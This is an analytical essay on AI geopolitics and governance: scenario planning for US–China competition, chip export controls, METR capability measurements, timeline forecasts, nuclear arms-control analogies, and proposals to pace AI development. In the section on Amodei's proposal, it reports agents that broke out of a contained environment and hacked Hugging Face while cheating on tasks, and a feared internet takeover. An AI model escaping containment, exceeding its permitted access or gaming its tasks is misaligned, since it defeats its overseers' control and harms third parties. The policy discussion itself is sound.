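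James Davidson and Matthew Slaughter seem to expect faster adoption. According to Lara Translate's summary of *How to Survive the AI Shock*, more than half of American adults were using AI tools three years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas factory robots took sixty years to reach 12 percent adoption. The comparison isn't quite fair, because anyone can open a chatbot for free, while robots are expensive and need a factory. But it does suggest that employees can start using AI long before their employer has a policy on it. Davidson and Slaughter too recommend insurance against lost wages, so the proposal appeals to people with rather different views of how fast adoption will be.

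### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Governments can't wait for these people to agree. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) observe that national security leaders rarely get to choose their priorities. The attacks of September 11 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and an AI crisis could force a similar change. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman offer a method for planning without knowing what is coming. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman is a law student who built AI systems for the government.

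They ask three questions:

1. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged"? Bounded means that progress hits limits, at least for a while. Jagged means that AI is excellent at some things, such as mathematics, and poor at others, such as judgment.
2. Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, or will catching up be slow and expensive?
3. Is China racing to build the most advanced models, or does it plan to imitate American ones and concentrate on using them?

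Three questions with two answers each give eight possible worlds. Export controls on advanced chips, which the Biden administration imposed on China in October 2022, are a good policy to test across them because so much else depends on compute. Sullivan and Feldman discuss the controls directly only for the four worlds in which China is racing. For the other four, the table lists their closest advice.

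| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China | Chip controls, or the nearest advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as Washington can enforce |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Keep compute, models and talent secure |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy time |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Perhaps use a brief lead to block others |
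| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Valuable, but avoid hindering the spread of American systems |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | Share access with partners and keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Less benefit; they may even undermine the spread of American systems |
| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | Concentrate on getting American and allied systems into use |

The controls may achieve nothing in world 3, where superintelligence is coming, but are worth having in world 5, where it isn't. For this policy, then, whether rivals can copy a breakthrough seems to matter more than whether AGI is near. This is surprising because critics often attribute the controls to overexcitement about AGI. The political scientist Henry Farrell wrote in Lawfare in 2025 that the Biden administration had bet national security on AGI being "right around the corner," and in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*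 he connects the chip strategy with the argument over AGI. Officials may have reasoned that way, but their policy can still be right for a different reason, although Sullivan is not a neutral judge of it.

The controls also make world 1 more likely and world 3 less likely, because China will find it harder to catch up if it can't buy good chips. Selling chips has the opposite effect. In December 2025 Trump decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, and Kahl worries that this will help China spread its cheaper systems abroad. Mallaby would loosen the controls somewhat if China agreed to help keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, who worry him more than the possibility of America losing its lead. He estimates that China is only about eight months behind and, if it continues as it has, would soon let anyone download a model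 capable of serious cyberattacks.

To use the matrix, officials pick the world they think most likely as a base case and test each policy against it. They then hedge against the worst of the others, even if those are improbable. Sullivan and Feldman want the intelligence agencies to watch for signs that the odds have changed. This is sensible, and it would improve a lot of arguments in which people recommend opposite policies because they assume different futures without saying so.

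The matrix leaves out time. It puts world 1 in 2028 and world 1 in 2045 in the same box, though new power stations and a trained civil service would be ready only by the later date. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if models keep improving predictably with size, data and compute, as many lab leaders expect, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. A plan that takes six years to carry out would then come too late. Sullivan and Feldman also put off the question of whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous, which they suggest adding to the matrix if superintelligence turns out to be within reach.

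### The evidence of November 2026

METR's newest measurements are evidence against the view that progress was leveling off. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

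Models do less well on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model very effectively when a computer can check its answers, which is harder to do for tasks like choosing a research direction. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, however.

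To use Sullivan and Feldman's phrase "bounded and jagged," AI is still jagged, but these results show little sign that it is bounded.

The stronger claim, that AI is speeding up its own development, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible readings.

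Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecast sharply. Its previous updates in 2026 had been much calmer:

- In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
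- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

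The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It also depends on METR's estimate for one company, which is the main reason the forecast changed. If that estimate is wrong, much of the revision is unsupported. A forecast that barely moved in August and then jumped in November isn't reliable enough for planning to the month. Even so, Horowitz and Kahn's suggestion that the competition would probably last a generation now conflicts with measurements as well as enthusiasts' hopes.

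Fast progress still doesn't prove that the first country to reach AGI would win everything. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the METR assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough that the next one came at least as quickly. A doubling of speed without running short of compute for experiments rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later. The leader would then have a very good AI research program and rivals would have time to catch up, which is roughly the competition Kahl describes.

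### Which advice survives a short timeline?

Suppose an official in January 2026 put the chance of superintelligence at 20 percent and gave even odds on the other two questions. If the three answers were independent, world 1, the arms race, would have a probability of 5 percent. If the official then raised the chance of superintelligence to 60 percent after seeing the November evidence, world 1 would rise to 15 percent. But the answers aren't independent, since Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing if it sees superintelligence coming. With an 80 percent chance that China races, world 1 reaches 24 percent, level with world 3 and ahead of all the others. These inputs are invented, but a similar change in real estimates could turn what looked like a remote worst case into a future that a government has to prepare for.

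Much of Horowitz and Kahn's advice is still useful in that situation. A government with well-organized data and employees who can use AI will be better placed in nearly all of the eight worlds. If AI finds software flaws faster, agencies will need AI to help fix them. Wage insurance is still useful too, because the government can set it up before it knows how many people will claim.

Horowitz and Kahn's order of priorities is less convincing. They account for the wasted money and slower adoption that could result from preparing for AGI that doesn't come, but not for the harm of failing to prepare for AGI that does. Only one of their remedies, support for university research in AI safety, addresses whether people could control a much more capable system. Procurement programs that take several years might also finish too late. If AGI does arrive, rapid adoption could leave agencies dependent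 on systems that no one yet knows how to control.

None of this justifies racing to build AGI. If rivals can copy the winning system within months, the winner gets only a short lead at enormous expense. If the winner can't control the system, coming first is worth nothing. Someone who expects AGI soon has reason to prepare quickly, and could reasonably want to build it more slowly.

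## Should AI development be slowed, and could rivals agree to it?

People who want to restrain AI propose several different measures. A pause would stop work on stronger models, at least for a while. A slowdown, or "pacing," would let that work continue more slowly. A limit on particular abilities would allow most progress but stop companies from building or releasing models that can, for example, design a pathogen. Governments would have to verify each measure differently. To trust a rival's pause, a government would need to know that no large training run is under way anywhere in that country. To trust a limit on abilities, it would need someone to test the rival's best models, which are probably among the rival's most closely guarded secrets.

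### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, from October 2023, Kissinger and Allison look to the Cold War for guidance. They open with the 78 years since the Second World War, the longest period in modern times without a great-power war. In 1945, they write, nobody could imagine countries going the next seven decades without using a nuclear weapon again. They want America and China to cooperate on AI in the same spirit. According to The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, Kissinger suggested that the two countries' leaders begin at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Allison (2024) later recommended the nuclear history for perspective, since nobody has confident answers about AI's risks.

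The argument starts from the superpowers' restraint in using nuclear weapons, but they kept building them, and the world had around 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. A similar habit of not using AI in certain ways could prevent some wars. But a model that escapes its developer's control could do damage before anyone decides to use it, so restraint would have to begin while companies are building it, and the nuclear powers were bad at that kind of restraint.

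They were also limited by what they could detect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its three warnings for AI with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the American and Soviet positions differed only on the number of on-site inspections. The Americans wanted about seven a year, because instruments couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. They eventually banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and carried on testing underground. AI research is more like the underground tests, because a satellite can photograph a large data center but can't show whether the chips inside are running an existing model for customers or training a new one.

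Inspectors would also find it harder to verify the destruction of an AI model than of a missile, because a company could delete the model in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. A treaty is therefore more likely to succeed in limiting the training of new models, which still takes many scarce chips, than in eliminating old ones.

Companies own the leading American AI models, whereas the missiles scrapped under Cold War treaties belonged to the governments that signed them. Washington would have to impose any AI treaty on firms whose investors expect better models every few months. That makes a deal harder to reach, though perhaps easier to monitor in the United States, where companies have outside auditors and employees who talk to reporters. Inspectors could rely on far fewer such sources in China.

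When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June 2026, it cited the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Under the 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left through the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Similar access would be useful for AI, but inspectors at a gate would not see a model being sent out over a network. The treaty also ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it.

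Verification may still be possible. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) argues that efforts to verify limits on AI can learn from the long and difficult experience with nuclear weapons. Panda warns against planning around the worst case and insists that definitions are critical, however annoying they are to write. An AI agreement, for example, would have to define "research that improves AI" when the same engineers and chips also serve customers. Panda wants experts to start the technical work now, even if a political agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange among verification experts. This seems right, because the work costs little and a government that suddenly wanted a treaty would have no way to check compliance without it.

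### The case for speed

Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing AI development. Buchanan and Collins (2025), who had both worked in the Biden White House, set out to explain in *The AI Grand Bargain* what America needs "to win the innovation race." A bargain between government and industry could include substantial safety measures if companies accepted stricter testing in return for power plants and permits.

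The Trump administration has asked for little in return. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes its terms in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, stop states from regulating AI development and create no new federal regulator. In June, Trump signed an order that asks some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release. He had postponed an earlier order in May, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China.

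That lead justifies taking large risks only if it would last. In the extreme version of the argument, the first country with superintelligence could dominate all the others permanently. But China has nuclear weapons, and Kissinger and Allison ask whether AI could erode the deterrents that underpin today's world order. AI might help to find submarines and mobile launchers. However, the leading country would need to be almost certain of destroying or disabling every missile, and no one could test such an attack beforehand. A rival that expected this capability could build more missiles, hide them better or make threats before it was ready. A lead in AI could still bring America enormous wealth and a better army without giving it control over China.

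### Two AI empires

In October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published an essay by Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral candidate Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, who had earlier written with Kissinger about the danger of a race. They treat the United States and China as a new kind of empire. The two control the models, chips, data centers and capital that other countries need for advanced AI, so those countries come to depend on them without conquest or a formal alliance.

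In an essay that Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) carries in Chinese translation, Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that empires more often fall because holding on to their possessions exhausts them than because invaders conquer them. Britain had to sell imperial assets after 1945 because of its war debts, and the Qing dynasty failed to industrialize or reform its bureaucracy. Their most relevant example is HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906. It was the first battleship to carry only big guns, and it made the rest of Britain's battle fleet obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. The arms race that followed nearly doubled British naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was promising old-age pensions.

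From this they conclude that the decisive question may be who can pay for the AI race, rather than who reaches AGI first. They propose a trilemma, different from Mallaby's, in which a great power can have only two of technological leadership, global military commitments and generous welfare. America has the best chips and models but an aging electricity grid. China has plenty of power and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. The new element, as Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarizes their view, is that the cycle of expansion and collapse now runs at machine speed.

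The *Dreadnought* shows why we shouldn't assume that whoever makes a breakthrough will keep its benefits, but it is a weaker example of overstretch than it first appears. Britain spent heavily, but it still had considerably more of these ships than Germany when war began in 1914. British taxpayers also paid for the navy directly, whereas private investors pay for most American data centers. A crash would hurt those investors first and would affect the pension budget only if the government rescued them or lost a lot of tax revenue.

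Andrew Watt, in a comment on the essay, also objects to its treatment of debt. Watt argues that borrowing in a state's own currency differs from borrowing in a foreign one, and that writers should separate financial claims from real resources. This weakens the comparison with postwar Britain, but much of the argument survives, because electricity, chips and skilled workers are real resources. Ferguson's working paper lists nine constraints on the AI race. They include those three, the supply of training data and a growing public backlash, but not regulation.

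Overstretch gives both governments a reason to want limits, though it doesn't make them agree. Each may hope that the other will run out of money first. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt also worry that the two could go to war over Taiwan, which makes chips that neither side can replace. According to Huxiu's summary, they see AI arms control as a way to reduce the tension. It would restrict models with extreme abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biological design, and set thresholds that a model must meet before release. Such limits would be hard to supervise, according to the same summary.

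These limits on particular abilities make most sense as protection against misuse. A release threshold does less to prevent loss of control, because a company can lose control of a model it has never released.

### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson's working paper, from June 2026, makes a fuller argument for arms control. It describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, and compares them with the races in illegal drugs and nuclear weapons of the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1957 Kissinger argued that threatening all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be believable. Five years later the Cuban missile crisis nearly caused such a war. Limits on testing, the spread of weapons and eventually the superpowers' arsenals came afterwards. Ferguson wants to reach the equivalent of détente quickly this time, and expects that less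 competition with China would reduce the need for what the paper calls "mafia-like behavior" by American AI companies.

One of Ferguson's reasons for alarm comes from the historian Matthew Lowenstein, who compares people facing superintelligence to horses after the engine was invented. The number of American farm horses fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to 1.6 million in 1974, because people no longer had much use for them. The comparison shows how badly a less intelligent species can do once it stops being useful. It is less useful as a forecast, because people can still decide how to build AI, whereas horses had no say in whether people built tractors.

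Ferguson's claim that détente would calm the companies is only partly convincing. Détente would take away their best excuse for haste, but Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with each other for customers and investors, so they would need domestic rules as well. One of the paper's good examples of how such rules could work is the common safety institute that every American nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Ferguson quotes Andy Hall's four conditions for such an arrangement: expert independent assessment, consequences for staying out, broad participation, and regulators, insurers or courts to back it up. The federal center for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns.

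### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

The most prominent call for a slowdown came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The essay appeared on his own website, and neither it nor the replies below were published in *Foreign Affairs*. First, he argued, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on their assigned tasks. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

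The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such cooperation difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due attention to verification.

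Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, although it is also convenient for a company that spent those years catching up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down, and objects to letting the industry police itself. That is a good reason to want a public agency to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

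In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. It described an outright pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

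The AI Futures Project replied the next day that this was a step in the right direction but much too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the group's estimates of how much time each measure would gain:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to an AI that fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to one that can do nearly all white-collar work |
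| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Delaying one large training run by 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous abilities |

The last figure is so small because researchers keep working while the training run is delayed. The figures for the longer waiting period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All the figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

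The main disagreement is over how long it would take to learn to control superintelligent AI. Lifland thinks safety requires slowing development for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore requires an agreement between the two countries. The AI Futures Project would have America pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

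Even Amodei's shorter estimate is a problem for a purely domestic plan. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts the American research lead at only a few months, so slowing down for a year or two would erase it. Parrack still thinks the US can slow down, because it has a more important advantage in its AI compute, which is about nine times China's. It could slow research while continuing to use AI widely. This works if the gains come mostly from running many copies of good models. But if China kept going and reached self-improving AI first, its better models might make up for having fewer chips.

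In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the companies will slow down much. Martin writes that they face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down unless the others do too. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed Amodei's idea within a day, but AI stocks then fell, and AI investment may reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. Martin also considers an indefinite pause impractical, since people in the industry assume somebody will eventually build whatever is possible.

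A standard way out of a prisoner's dilemma within one country is for the government to punish whoever breaks the agreement. The US government could do that to American companies, but nobody can do it to both the US government and the Chinese government.

### What might Beijing accept?

The United States and China have already reached some limited agreements. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI, but concedes that it may sound like an easy one. It required no inspections or changes to research. In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could at least keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. That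 month, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judged that neither country was ready to slow down but that they still had plenty to discuss.

A slowdown is harder to agree on because it could lock in America's lead over China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to encourage a mutual deal with "the threat of throttling." The Cold War supports the first claim, since Moscow agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, once its arsenal was roughly as large as America's. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking cooperation, and Parrack's case depends on the compute gap, so the conditions that make a slowdown acceptable to America also make it unattractive to China. Washington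 might have to offer more chips as China accepts more inspection, and it would be hard to persuade Congress to agree to that.

Limiting particular abilities avoids much of this problem. China does not lose ground if both countries stop their companies from releasing models that help amateurs make pathogens, and each country has its own reasons to fear terrorists. They could begin by sharing test methods without sharing the models. Such an agreement would do little about an AI that escapes its developer, which was half of Amodei's reason for wanting to slow down.
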